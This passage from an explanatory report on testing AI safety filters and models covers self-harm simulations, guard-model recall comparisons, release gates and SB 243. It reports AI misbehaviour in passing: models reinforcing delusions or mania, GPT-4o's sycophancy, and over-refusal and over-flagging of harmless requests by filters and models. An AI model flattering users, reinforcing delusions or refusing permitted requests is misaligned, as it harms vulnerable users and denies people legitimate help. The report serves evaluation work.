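The same August 2026 update reports tests with simulated users, which OpenAI describes as realistic yet adversarial. Graders check every message the model writes, whereas OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final response. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. These conversations also target known weaknesses.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
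|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 0.846 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| Mental health, simulated users | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.961 |

Tests with simulated users can reveal a decline that tests on fixed conversations miss. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the model it replaced on fixed conversations about self-harm, but with simulated users the share of unacceptable messages rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase.

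It is less clear whether the decline affects real users. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may push the model in ways that real people rarely do, or too few people in the online experiments may have had conversations like the simulated ones for an increase to show. Online experiments are worst at measuring rare failures, so I would not dismiss the decline in simulation because it did not appear online.

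The failure rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. Suppose each conversation contains ten replies. If failures occur independently, a failure rate of 9.9% per message means that about 65% of conversations contain at least one. If instead every reply fails in some conversations and none fail in the rest, 9.9% of conversations are affected. For the June model, the same two assumptions give 29% and 3.3%. Someone in crisis experiences a whole conversation, so a report should give both the share of messages that fail and the share of conversations with any failure.

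OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6. Its card for Astra reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated users in all three areas, and on separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI ran the production benchmarks on Astra without system-level safeguards, so those results, too, describe the model's behaviour.

### Voice

Spoken conversations add pauses, interruptions and tone of voice. For its *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI built one test from real audio and another from synthetic speech. The real recordings came from users who had chosen to share them. OpenAI checked their permissions and whether they had since opted out, then removed personal details. These steps protect people but limit the sample to users willing to share, who may not be typical of those who talk about suicide.

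The card compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind the older Advanced Voice Mode:

| Category | Real audio, old → new | Synthetic audio, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |

On mental health, the new model gained 27 points with synthetic prompts and none with real ones. On emotional reliance, it gained 19 points on synthetic audio, while its score on real audio fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. OpenAI generated the synthetic prompts from its safety policies and related guidance, while the real recordings often have longer histories and more ambiguous content. A team with only synthetic audio would have reported large improvements in all three areas.

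These tests may also miss cues that speech carries and text doesn't. OpenAI transcribes the real audio before generating and grading the response, so if the model works from the transcript, a shaking voice can't affect the result. The scores cover the voice models working with the larger models they pass complex work to, and it is unclear from the card whether the live safety checks were active.

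### Grading for help as well as harm

A curt refusal to a suicidal user would presumably pass a test that uses the not_unsafe score, as it does in AILuminate. Benchmarks that reward useful responses need more detailed criteria.

OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a benchmark of mental health conversations, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI argues that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and judged success by broad criteria set in advance, which left a gap in what was known about everyday stress, difficult relationships and caring for someone else. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically written news brief, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria. With weights, a missed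 sign of danger can lower the score more than a clumsy phrase does.

MentalHealthBench has quickly become part of OpenAI's routine testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both include it along with the simulated-user tests. The benchmark and the simulated-user tests are useful together because a model can avoid every prohibited response in a long conversation and still be of little help to the person in it.

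*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) uses 610 conversations relevant to mental health from HealthBench, OpenAI's general health benchmark. Clinicians confirmed the selection, and three language models graded responses from 20 models. The leading models were statistically tied, so a developer can't use the ranking to identify the best one. The study also measured refusals and treated them as relevant to safety.

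### Should a filter block conversations about self-harm?

The case for blocking goes roughly like this:

1. A wrong response to someone at risk of suicide can do irreversible harm.
2. Nobody can check in advance everything that a model might write in a long conversation.
3. A block prevents the model from writing anything harmful.
4. The filter should therefore block whenever it detects a risk of self-harm.

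The first two premises are true, and the argument was stronger when models were worse. Transluce notes that older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 have been associated with cases of suicide and psychosis. In its tests through the developer API, those two and Claude Opus 4 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of simulated conversations. The rates for the newest models ranged from about 2% to 36%. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected people with human support more often.

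The third premise leaves out the harm that blocking can do. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may see only an error. A filter that blocks the message prevents the response OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to give in such moments, which is to recognise the distress, respond with care and guide people toward real-world support.

But a supportive model doesn't always provide the referral. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported in TIME on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but frequently poor at referring users to help. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, gives figures for DistressBench, an October 2026 study by the data company Scale AI. In about 35% of test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the distress but did not mention resources such as a suicide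 hotline. The figure is a share of conversations, not chatbots as the headline states. The problem was worst in multi-turn conversations, where the models tended to offer only sympathy.

*K-Bench* is more favourable and concludes that current models can perform "remarkably well" when risk emerges gradually. Both findings can be true, because a model can respond skilfully and warmly for 20 turns without giving a phone number. DistressBench's result is still a serious objection to leaving referrals entirely to the model.

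A filter's flag can fill this gap by triggering a helpline notice while the model keeps answering. The only general way Transluce found consumer chatbot apps to be safer than the developer API was that they showed resource banners. The voice system can respond in more ways, by steering or interrupting the reply, playing a spoken safety message, showing support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, ending the call.

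It is therefore reasonable to block a request for self-harm instructions, or any response that contains such instructions, as long as the user is still shown where to get help. Blocking is a poor default when a user discloses distress. An operator whose model has not been tested in such conversations, or has done badly in them, may be right to interrupt, but should show a prepared crisis message instead of an error.

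Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that it might be about the user, and occasionally with farewell notes to loved ones. The right response to such requests depends on the rest of the conversation. A filter that receives only the latest message can't distinguish a novelist from someone writing about themselves.

For the example endpoint, each self-harm conversation needs an expected outcome more specific than "block" or "allow". The team could record separately whether the endpoint withheld harmful content, whether the user received a supportive reply, and whether a referral appeared. Suppose it tests three configurations on 100 conversations in which someone discloses suicidal thoughts:

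| Configuration | No harmful reply | Supportive reply | Referral shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks with a bare error | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Model answers | 98 | 90 | 65 |
| Model answers, filter triggers a helpline notice | 98 | 90 | 100 |

A benchmark that counted only harmful replies would rank the first configuration highest. The third looks best to me, but the two harmful replies still need fixing, and the table can't show how many people would call the helpline.

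## What comparisons of filters have found

Most published comparisons test filters on single messages, with no served model behind them. The studies' overall rankings often conflict, partly because each study uses its own data and labels. Results for hate, self-harm and violence are easier to compare, but few studies report them separately.

### Recall by kind of harm

Harsh and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. They sent 79,331 English texts from four public datasets to 14 open guard models as prompts. These are the recalls for seven of the models:

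| Guard model | Parameters | Violence | Suicide and self-harm | Hate | All unsafe texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 98.0% | 97.7% | 89.2% | 84.0% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 95.6% | 93.1% | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 96.9% | 96.0% | 81.1% | 73.8% |
| MD-Judge | 7 billion | 98.9% | 99.4% | 80.7% | 70.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 69.7% | 96.0% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
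| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 80.7% | 81.5% | 32.8% | 33.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 36.5% | 61.3% | 34.1% | 24.9% |

Self-harm looks like the easiest of the three categories to detect, with an average recall of 78% across all 14 models, against 71% for violence and 62% for hate. But only 173 of the texts concern suicide or self-harm, so MD-Judge's lead over Qwen Guard in this category amounts to three texts. The benchmark also has no safe texts chosen to resemble the self-harm texts, because every safe text comes from a collection of web text scored for toxicity. A filter that flagged every mention of suicide would have a recall of 100% and probably few extra false positives.

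The published false positives need checking before anyone relies on them, because the paper's figures for precision are inconsistent. The main results give ShieldGemma a precision of 82%, which implies that it flagged about 12% of the safe texts. The paper's chart of correct and incorrect verdicts implies a precision of 68%, with 26% of the safe texts flagged. Recall is the same in both places for every model, but precision matches only for Qwen Guard.

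OpenAI publishes a score for every category of its moderation model, tested alone on public data. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Category | Score | Its subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Minors 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent 0.826, instructions 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening 0.711 |
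| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent 0.725 |

The lowest score is for threatening harassment, which matters for tests of violence because it includes threats against a person.

Every subcategory scores lower than the category it belongs to. Rarity may explain some of the gap, because precision falls when fewer of the texts belong to a category. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of texts in each category, so a developer can't tell how much rarity lowered the score of 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The tests date from September 2024, although OpenAI published the document in June 2026.

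The choice of filter seems to matter most for hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Google's Perspective, and four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They concluded that the outcome for a piece of hate speech depends fundamentally on which system evaluates it. This disagreement doesn't show which system is wrong, but it does mean that an operator who changes filters also changes the policy users experience, even if the written policy stays the same.

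### Opposite errors and overconfidence

Two filters with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) took about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven public benchmarks and asked every system whether to flag each one. It tested six general-purpose open models and four guard models, plus three reference models outside the main ranking. The labels come from the original benchmarks, and two newer models that relabelled a sample of 150 items agreed closely with them.

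| General-purpose model | Acceptable items flagged | Harmful items missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 26% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 68% |

Llama flagged almost everything, and OLMo let more than half of the harmful items through, including a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Llama and Mistral flagged someone's description of coming out to their parents.

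Whether a model appears too strict or too lenient depends partly on the prompt. Rewording the policy left the direction of error unchanged in 11 of 12 checks, but switching which of the letters A and B meant "flag" and which meant "do not flag" reversed it in 4 of the 12, all with Gemma or OLMo. A team that uses a general-purpose model as a filter should test both letter assignments before concluding that the model errs in either direction.

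All six general-purpose models were overconfident. On average they gave their decisions a probability of 94% and were right 74% of the time. Hu reduced the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds behind each probability by a constant fitted on labelled items. With a constant of 3, for example, a probability of 94% becomes about 71%. Scaling doesn't change the order of the items or the decisions at a threshold of 50%, so it makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't help the models detect more harmful content.

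When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%, and Gemma's fell from 17% to 8%. OLMo's was still 25% because many of its misses were confident ones, so its confidence doesn't help a team choose which items to send to human reviewers.

The four guard models (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis) each flagged fewer acceptable items than the general-purpose models, which flagged 33% on average. That average is easy to beat because Llama 3.1 alone raises it from about 22%. Flagging less also led some of the guard models to miss harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them and ShieldGemma 50.2%.

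Hu also finds that OLMo would have the lowest expected loss of the models when harmful content is rare, but the calculation leaves out the option of having no filter. If 1% of items are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong flag, OLMo's expected loss is 0.99 × 0.098 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.541, or about 0.15 per item. Letting everything through gives 0.10. At the error rates measured here, an operator with such traffic would do better with no filter than with any of these models, unless OLMo's false positive rate on ordinary messages turns out to be much lower.

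### Two comparisons from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes benchmarks of AI models, has compared both guard models and endpoints. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, it ran guard models and OpenAI's moderation service on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, and the models tested include several versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard models. Artificial Analysis describes the analysis as independent and prints the instructions it gave each model, so other people can repeat the test. Still, NVIDIA's stake in the ranking is a reason to look closely at choices such as which datasets to include.

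The overall score is the average of F1 scores on three datasets, and these scores are hard to combine. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, are toxic, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.13 there. The same filter would have an F1 of 0.62 on XSTest, where 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe. The average also gives XSTest the same weight as ToxicChat, which has 5,083 prompts. The third dataset, WildGuardTest, comes from the developers of WildGuard, which may give that model an advantage. The comparison reports false positives and false negatives separately, but it does not report separate results for hate, violence and self-harm.

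Artificial Analysis also measures delay, sending 450 prompts one at a time. It ran the open models on its own hardware but called OpenAI's service over the internet, so only OpenAI's times include network delay.

The company's Safety Index, introduced on 1 December in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), instead combines five evaluations of whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Its subjects include self-harm, child safety and offensive hacking. It leaves out bias and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, which makes it a poor source on hate.

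Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the vendor's own endpoint, with whatever filters the vendor runs, and runs open models locally without any safety classifier. This setup is realistic for measuring what someone with bad intentions could get from each model. But the index compares whole endpoints with bare models, so an open model's score understates the safety of a product that puts a guard model in front of it. Artificial Analysis therefore distinguishes requests that the API blocked from those that the model itself refused, and a reader choosing between models needs that breakdown more than the combined score.

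*RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research rather than hate, self-harm or violence, sent identical prompts to 19 leading models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Access through Anthropic's API strongly predicted refusal. Of those refusals, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code, and the study attributes the effect to how requests reach the model rather than to the model's weights.

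### Scored on somebody else's policy

Any ranking of filters may reflect how closely each vendor's policy matches the benchmark's, as well as how well the filters detect harm. A vendor builds a filter to enforce its own policy, but the benchmark's labels follow a different one. When a filter passes a text that its vendor's policy allows but the benchmark labels harmful, it counts as a miss.

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also called POLY-GUARD, collected more than 150 policies from eight fields, including social media, finance and law, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them. Language models with little safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule, along with safe texts on the same topic. Azure's filter had an F1 of 0.0% on finance and 0.6% on law. None of its four categories covers insider trading, so it would be expected to allow a request for help with it. These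 scores reflect the filter's scope and don't measure how well it detects hate.

ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, was designed to detect sexually explicit, dangerous, hateful and harassing content, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that includes it among 18 guard models. Hu reports that ShieldGemma missed most of the harms in BeaverTails and attributes this to its narrow policy. That explanation is reasonable for BeaverTails, which covers a much wider range of harms.

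ShieldGemma's named categories don't explain its results in the comparison of 14 models. It caught 96% of the self-harm texts, although self-harm isn't one of its four categories, probably because its "dangerous" category covers people who harm themselves. It caught only 65% of the hate and 16.5% of the harassment, both of which are in its policy. The labels may be at fault, since they may define harassment differently from ShieldGemma's policy. Most of the harassment texts are fragments of web pages with labels based on toxicity scores, whereas Google designed ShieldGemma to check prompts and responses.

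Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of the harm that Harsh and colleagues call explicit and 83% of the harm they call implicit, and they suggest that this is because it relies on keywords. Their explanation has a similar problem. The implicit group appears to consist of harassment, profanity and threats, whose miss rates average 83%. But profanity is the easiest of all to find by keyword, and Llama Guard missed 88% of it. A simpler explanation is that its policy doesn't list swearing as a hazard.

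Some evaluators try to remove the mismatch by giving filters the benchmark's policy. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which covers AI companions, puts its 13 categories into Llama Guard 3's policy slot and gives gpt-oss-safeguard the same instructions as the general-purpose models. Qwen3Guard keeps its own policy because its template is fixed. For naming risk categories, *TRACE* tests only the four guard models that accept categories from the user.

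This makes comparisons fairer, but scores then also depend on the quality of the policy text. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad guideline for ShieldGemma that goes beyond its advertised categories, which it says makes the task broader, not easier. A low score could then mean that the model can't follow an unfamiliar policy. This could also explain gpt-oss-safeguard's recall of 25% in the comparison of 14 models, since OpenAI designed that model to work from a policy that the user supplies.

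The objection may excuse the filter, but it doesn't protect the operator's users. If the example endpoint's policy forbids promoting disordered eating and the filter's policy doesn't mention it, texts that promote it will get through. An operator choosing a filter should therefore score every candidate on the operator's own full policy. Scoring the items inside the filter's stated scope separately helps show whether a missed category needs a better filter or only a different setting.

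### Does size predict performance?

Harsh and colleagues conclude that "larger is not safer". The two largest models they tested, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, ranked 12th and 13th of 14 by recall. They describe an inverse correlation between size and performance, but the correlation they report is slightly positive (0.21). With 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong advantage for larger models.

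The models also come from different vendors and apply different policies, so the policy objection is strongest here. About 73% of the unsafe texts are web fragments rather than requests to a chatbot, and Llama Guard 4 does far better on the rest. It caught 81% of the violent texts, but several smaller models caught more, so policy can't explain all of its low ranking.

Comparing different sizes from one family removes most of the mismatch. Kang and colleagues did this for two families and found that the smaller model had the higher average F1 in both:

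| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.5% (1 billion parameters) | 42.3% (8 billion) |
| Granite Guardian | 77.4% (3 billion) | 74.9% (5 billion) |

Neither result is good evidence against larger models. The smaller Llama Guard's precision, calculated from its published F1 and recall, is between 48% and 51% in every field. Half of the items are harmful, so its flags were about as accurate as random flagging. Flagging half of the items at random would give an F1 of 50%, well above the larger model's average. The larger model's precision was 80% or more on the social-media items, where its policy fits best.

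The two Granite models mainly differ in how readily they flag content. On messaging platforms, the smaller model caught 82% of harmful items and wrongly flagged about 48% of safe ones, while the larger model caught 66% and wrongly flagged about 23%. With a different threshold, either might have performed better than the other.

Kang and colleagues left out a third family, ShieldGemma, because both of its models performed poorly. Its results showed the opposite trend, with the 9-billion-parameter model scoring a higher F1 than the 2-billion-parameter model in all 12 columns of their results. On messaging platforms, the scores were 39% and 5%.

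Other evidence also slightly favours larger models. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) tested three Llama Guard models on prompts about education and found that accuracy rose with size from 67% to 72%, while recall stayed between 48% and 51%. One of the prompts they missed asked for a way to cheat in a maths test, which Llama Guard's policy doesn't cover. In Safety-Flag, Qwen2.5 missed 9% of harmful items with 32 billion parameters and 26% with 7 billion, but the larger model flagged slightly more of the acceptable items.

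Model size is therefore a poor way to choose between vendors. Within a model family, a larger model is more likely to be better than worse, but the gain may be too small to justify the extra delay on every request.

### Do rankings hold across categories?

In the comparison of 14 models, Qwen Guard, MD-Judge and WildGuard have the highest recall for violence, hate and self-harm, though ShieldGemma ties with WildGuard on self-harm. MD-Judge ranks first on violence and self-harm, and Qwen Guard ranks first on hate.

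The ranking does not hold for other kinds of text. EthicalEye, a small yes-or-no classifier, caught 92% of the profanity and 90% of the harassment, more than any other model, but only 19% of the violence. A team that chose it for its results on abusive language would miss most violent requests.

Rankings also change with the data. Qwen Guard came first overall, but it caught only 55% of the 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, while the next four models caught all of them. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 47% in this comparison, but it averages 76% over seven English sets of prompts in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on a competing guard model. That difference is larger than most gaps between filters within either study.

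Four models appear in both of the largest comparisons. These are their recalls on all the unsafe texts in one and on the messaging items in the other:

| Guard model | Harsh and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 85.1% |
| MD-Judge, second version | 70.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 54.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 45.5% | 2.6% |

WildGuard and MD-Judge do well in both comparisons, which is better evidence of quality than first place in either one. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma rank in the opposite order in the two. Differences in policy could explain this, because social-media rules cover matters such as impersonation that ShieldGemma's policy doesn't. Some categories are also harder for nearly all the filters. On the items based on Instagram's rules, the 19 filters' average F1 was 71.5% for hate speech and 27.3% for misrepresenting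 one's identity.

### Do newer versions lose ground on older harms?

Kang and colleagues tested four versions of Llama Guard on the Instagram items and found that average F1 across 23 categories rose from 29% in the first version to 61% in the fourth. F1 for misinformation rose from 5% to 69%, but F1 for hate speech peaked at 77.7% in the third version and fell to 73.4% in the fourth. They warn that successive versions of a filter can gain new categories while getting worse at common ones.

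The policy objection is weak here because Meta develops Llama Guard and also writes Instagram's rules, which is partly why the researchers chose the platform. Chance is a bigger concern, since GuardSet-X averages roughly 250 items per risk category and a four-point fall on that many items could easily be noise. One small decline in one model family doesn't establish a pattern, but it is a good reason to retest hate detection after every update.

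Outside social media, their results show a much larger decline that their summary omits. Llama Guard 4 scores higher than Llama Guard 2 on all three groups of social-media items but lower on all nine other groups. On items based on the EU's data-protection law, F1 fell from 64% for Llama Guard 2 to 6% for Llama Guard 4. The newer version may follow Meta's policy more closely and not flag breaches that the policy never mentioned. Even so, a company that had relied on the older version to catch those breaches would have lost that protection by updating.

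Other filter families improved between versions. On the messaging items, MD-Judge's F1 rose from 2% to 74%, and OpenAI's newer moderation model scored 22%, up from 12% for the older one. These averages would not show a loss on self-harm or violence, so an operator has to compare the two versions on its own test items in each subcategory.

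## Using benchmark results to decide a release

After comparing two versions on its own test items, an operator has to decide whether the differences matter. A release gate is a rule that lets a new version ship only if its results meet stated conditions, which settles as much of that decision as possible in advance. The team should write the gate before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

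Models are also updated too often for a team to work out its standards from scratch each time. OpenAI published a safety report on updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7, 2026, and its list of such reports, *Deployment safety*, includes another update to Luna on October 29.

### A gate for the example endpoint

A change to the served model, filter version, threshold or policy should trigger the release gate, but each needs a different test. If only the threshold changes, the team can recount the errors from logged scores without running the filter again. If the policy changes, the filter's output stays the same but some labels become wrong, so people have to relabel those items before recounting the errors. If the filter changes, the team has to run the new version on all the stored prompts and responses. A new model doesn't affect the filter's results on stored text, but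 it writes different responses, so the team has to test the whole endpoint and grade the output.

A simple precaution is to rerun the approved version of the filter whenever the harness or grader changes and confirm that its results stay the same. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test. HealthBench doesn't measure content filters, but a similar mistake could lead to the wrong release decision for a filter.

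The core set of 7,200 items runs on every change and takes six minutes at 20 items a second. The full set of 23,040 items runs only for a new model, a new filter or a major policy change, mostly because people have to read the failures.

A filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 3% makes 180 misses and 108 wrong blocks on the core set. Most of these will be items the previous version also got wrong, so reviewers can concentrate on items whose result has changed and read a random sample of the rest. They sort each failure by cause: a wrong label, a gap in the policy, a fault in the harness, or a real error by the filter. If they correct a label, they have to rescore both versions, or the new version's score will include a gain that the old version would also have received.

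If a team has good reason to ship a version that failed, it should record an exception with the failed result, the reason for shipping, the person who accepted the risk, any extra protection and an expiry date. A narrower release may make the exception unnecessary. For example, if all the newly missed items are in Thai, the team can ship the new filter for the other seven languages and keep the old one for Thai.

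A version that passes goes to a small share of traffic first. Suppose the endpoint handles a million requests a day, 1 in 1,000 of them harmful, and the new filter gets 1% of the traffic. It will check 10,000 requests a day, about 10 of them harmful. If recall has fallen from 95% to 92%, the expected number of misses rises from 0.5 to 0.8 a day, which is too small a change for anyone to notice. If the false positive rate on ordinary requests has risen from 0.1% to 1%, wrong blocks rise from about 10 to 100 a day, and customers will probably complain within hours.

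A staged rollout is good at catching excessive blocking but poor at catching missed harm. To look for missed harm, the team can run the new filter alongside the old one on all traffic, without enforcing its decisions, and read a sample of the requests on which the two disagree. The team still needs to check a random sample of the requests that both filters pass.

The operator also needs a way to restore the previous version quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company withdrew a newly deployed version of GPT-4o because of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. For GPT-5, the company measured sycophancy on fixed conversations, where it fell 64% from GPT-4o, and in early experiments with real users, where it fell 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Sycophancy was common enough to measure live, but responses that encourage suicide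 should be far rarer, so a reassuring result from a short live experiment is much weaker evidence of safety.

### Three rules applied to one result

In the earlier comparison of two versions on one subcategory, recall fell from 190 of 200 items to 184, with 8 items newly missed and 2 newly caught. Three reasonable gates give different answers:

| Rule | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recall must be at least 93% | 92% | Fail |
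| Recall must not show a statistically significant fall | p ≈ 0.11 | Pass |
| The test must show that any loss is under 3 points | 95% interval for the change: −6.1 to +0.1 points | Fail |

The interval in the last row comes from the paired results. With b items newly missed, c newly caught and n in total, the change in recall is (c − b) / n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

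Here the change is −6 / 200, or −3 points, and the standard error is √(10 − 36/200) / 200, or 1.57 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the change, from −6.1 to +0.1 points. It includes zero, so the fall could be due to chance, but the true loss could also be as large as six points.

A fixed floor suits harms for which the operator can name a minimum acceptable recall. It also suits a first release, which has no earlier version to compare with. But an acceptable filter can fail by chance. If the floor is 93%, a filter with a true recall of 95% has about an 8% chance of scoring below it on 200 randomly chosen items. If the team applies the floor separately to all 18 subcategories, this filter will fail at least one of them about 77% of the time. The team should therefore retest a filter that fails narrowly on new items, with the number of retests fixed beforehand.

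The rule against significant regressions suits frequent, minor changes, because a team would soon stop trusting a gate that often reacted to chance. Its weakness is that small tests are more likely to miss real regressions. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests for users under 18, the score on eating disorders rose from 0.635 for GPT-5.5 Instant's June update to 0.808 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the company reports no statistically significant differences, so a 17-point fall could also have passed. If OpenAI treated the two runs as independent samples and used the usual 5% level, the test had fewer than about 50 conversations.

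Small losses can also add up. If two successive updates each newly miss 8 items and newly catch 2, both pass when each is compared with the version before it. If no item changes twice, recall falls from 95% to 89% over the two updates. Comparing the second update with the original version gives 16 newly missed items and 4 newly caught, with a p-value of about 0.01, so the gate holds it. The baseline should therefore be a fixed, approved version rather than the latest one.

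A non-inferiority test, which requires proof that any loss is small, suits a major replacement, especially where a miss could lead to a death. A benchmark of 200 items is rarely large enough to provide that proof. If the new version missed 5 items that the old one caught, and caught 5 that the old one missed, the confidence interval would be −3.1 to +3.1 points, and the new version would fail despite having no measured loss. If the two versions are truly equal and disagree on 5% of items, the team needs about 440 items for an 80% chance of passing.

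For the example endpoint, it makes sense to combine the rules. Each subcategory has a minimum recall. For each category, which has 1,200 harmful items, the results must show that any loss of recall is under 3 points. A significant fall in a subcategory's recall sends the release to human review even if the release passes the other two rules. The gate also needs limits on the false positive rate, because all three rules cover only recall.

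### AILuminate's grades and California's law

A company buying access to a model may not have the resources to build its own gate, so a published grade is an attractive substitute. AILuminate gives five, from "poor" to "excellent", both overall and for each hazard. MLCommons defines four of them by comparison with a reference system. The last column shows what the thresholds would mean if 2% of the reference system's responses were violations:

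| Grade | Rate of violating responses | With a 2% reference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very good | Under half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |

The bands are too wide to detect most regressions. In this example, a system's violation rate could rise from 1.2% to 2.8% and the grade would still be "good". Within a single hazard, 1,000 prompts are too few to confirm that a system meets the limit for the top grade. A system with no violations on those prompts could still have a true rate of up to about 0.3%, three times the limit.

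Ghosh and colleagues suggest using the results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, and they grade each hazard separately because different products face different hazards. An operator could reasonably require "very good" on suicide and self-harm before considering a model. The operator would still need its own release checks for updates, and for false positives, which AILuminate doesn't measure.

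The law gives operators even more discretion. California's SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report the number of referrals each year.

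SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but it sets no benchmark, minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. Nor can anyone derive one from the annual count of referrals. Ten thousand referrals could mean that a chatbot detects distress well, that it has many distressed users, or that it shows a helpline number to everyone who mentions death. An operator covered by the law should therefore add its own test to its release criteria. It can test the whole endpoint with messages that disclose suicidal thoughts, in every language it serves, and count how often the response includes a referral, treating a bare error from the filter as a failure.

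### Releases with known regressions

OpenAI has released models with statistically significant regressions on its own safety tests and published its reasons. The GPT-5 system card compares GPT-5's fast version with GPT-4o on the production benchmarks. The fast version did significantly better on requests for help with violent and non-violent crimes, but significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI promised improvements, particularly in those two areas.

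For sexual exploitation, researchers read the outputs and found that they broke the policy but were low in severity. This is a good reason to consider an exception, because the score counts mild and grave violations equally. For threatening hate, the card notes only that another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had a similar score of 0.724. That is a weaker reason, because if any released model can serve as the standard, a new model need only match the worst one. Evidence of how o4-mini's failures had affected users would have made the comparison more persuasive.

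Between August and October 2025, the score of ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model on threatening hate rose only slightly, from 0.780 to 0.791. With an expiry date on the exception, somebody would have had to decide whether that improvement was enough.

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol, despite significant regressions on gore (0.827 to 0.765) and disallowed sexual content (0.970 to 0.914), as well as the self-harm regression with simulated users described earlier. A strict rule against significant regressions would have held the release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also made roughly 60% fewer factual errors, including on medical questions, so holding it would have left users with the less accurate model for longer.

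The company responded to each regression differently. For sexual content, it added a safeguard outside the model to block graphic erotic text. For gore, it described extra protection for users it believes may be under 18. For self-harm, it cited online experiments that showed no increase in bad responses, and promised to keep monitoring.

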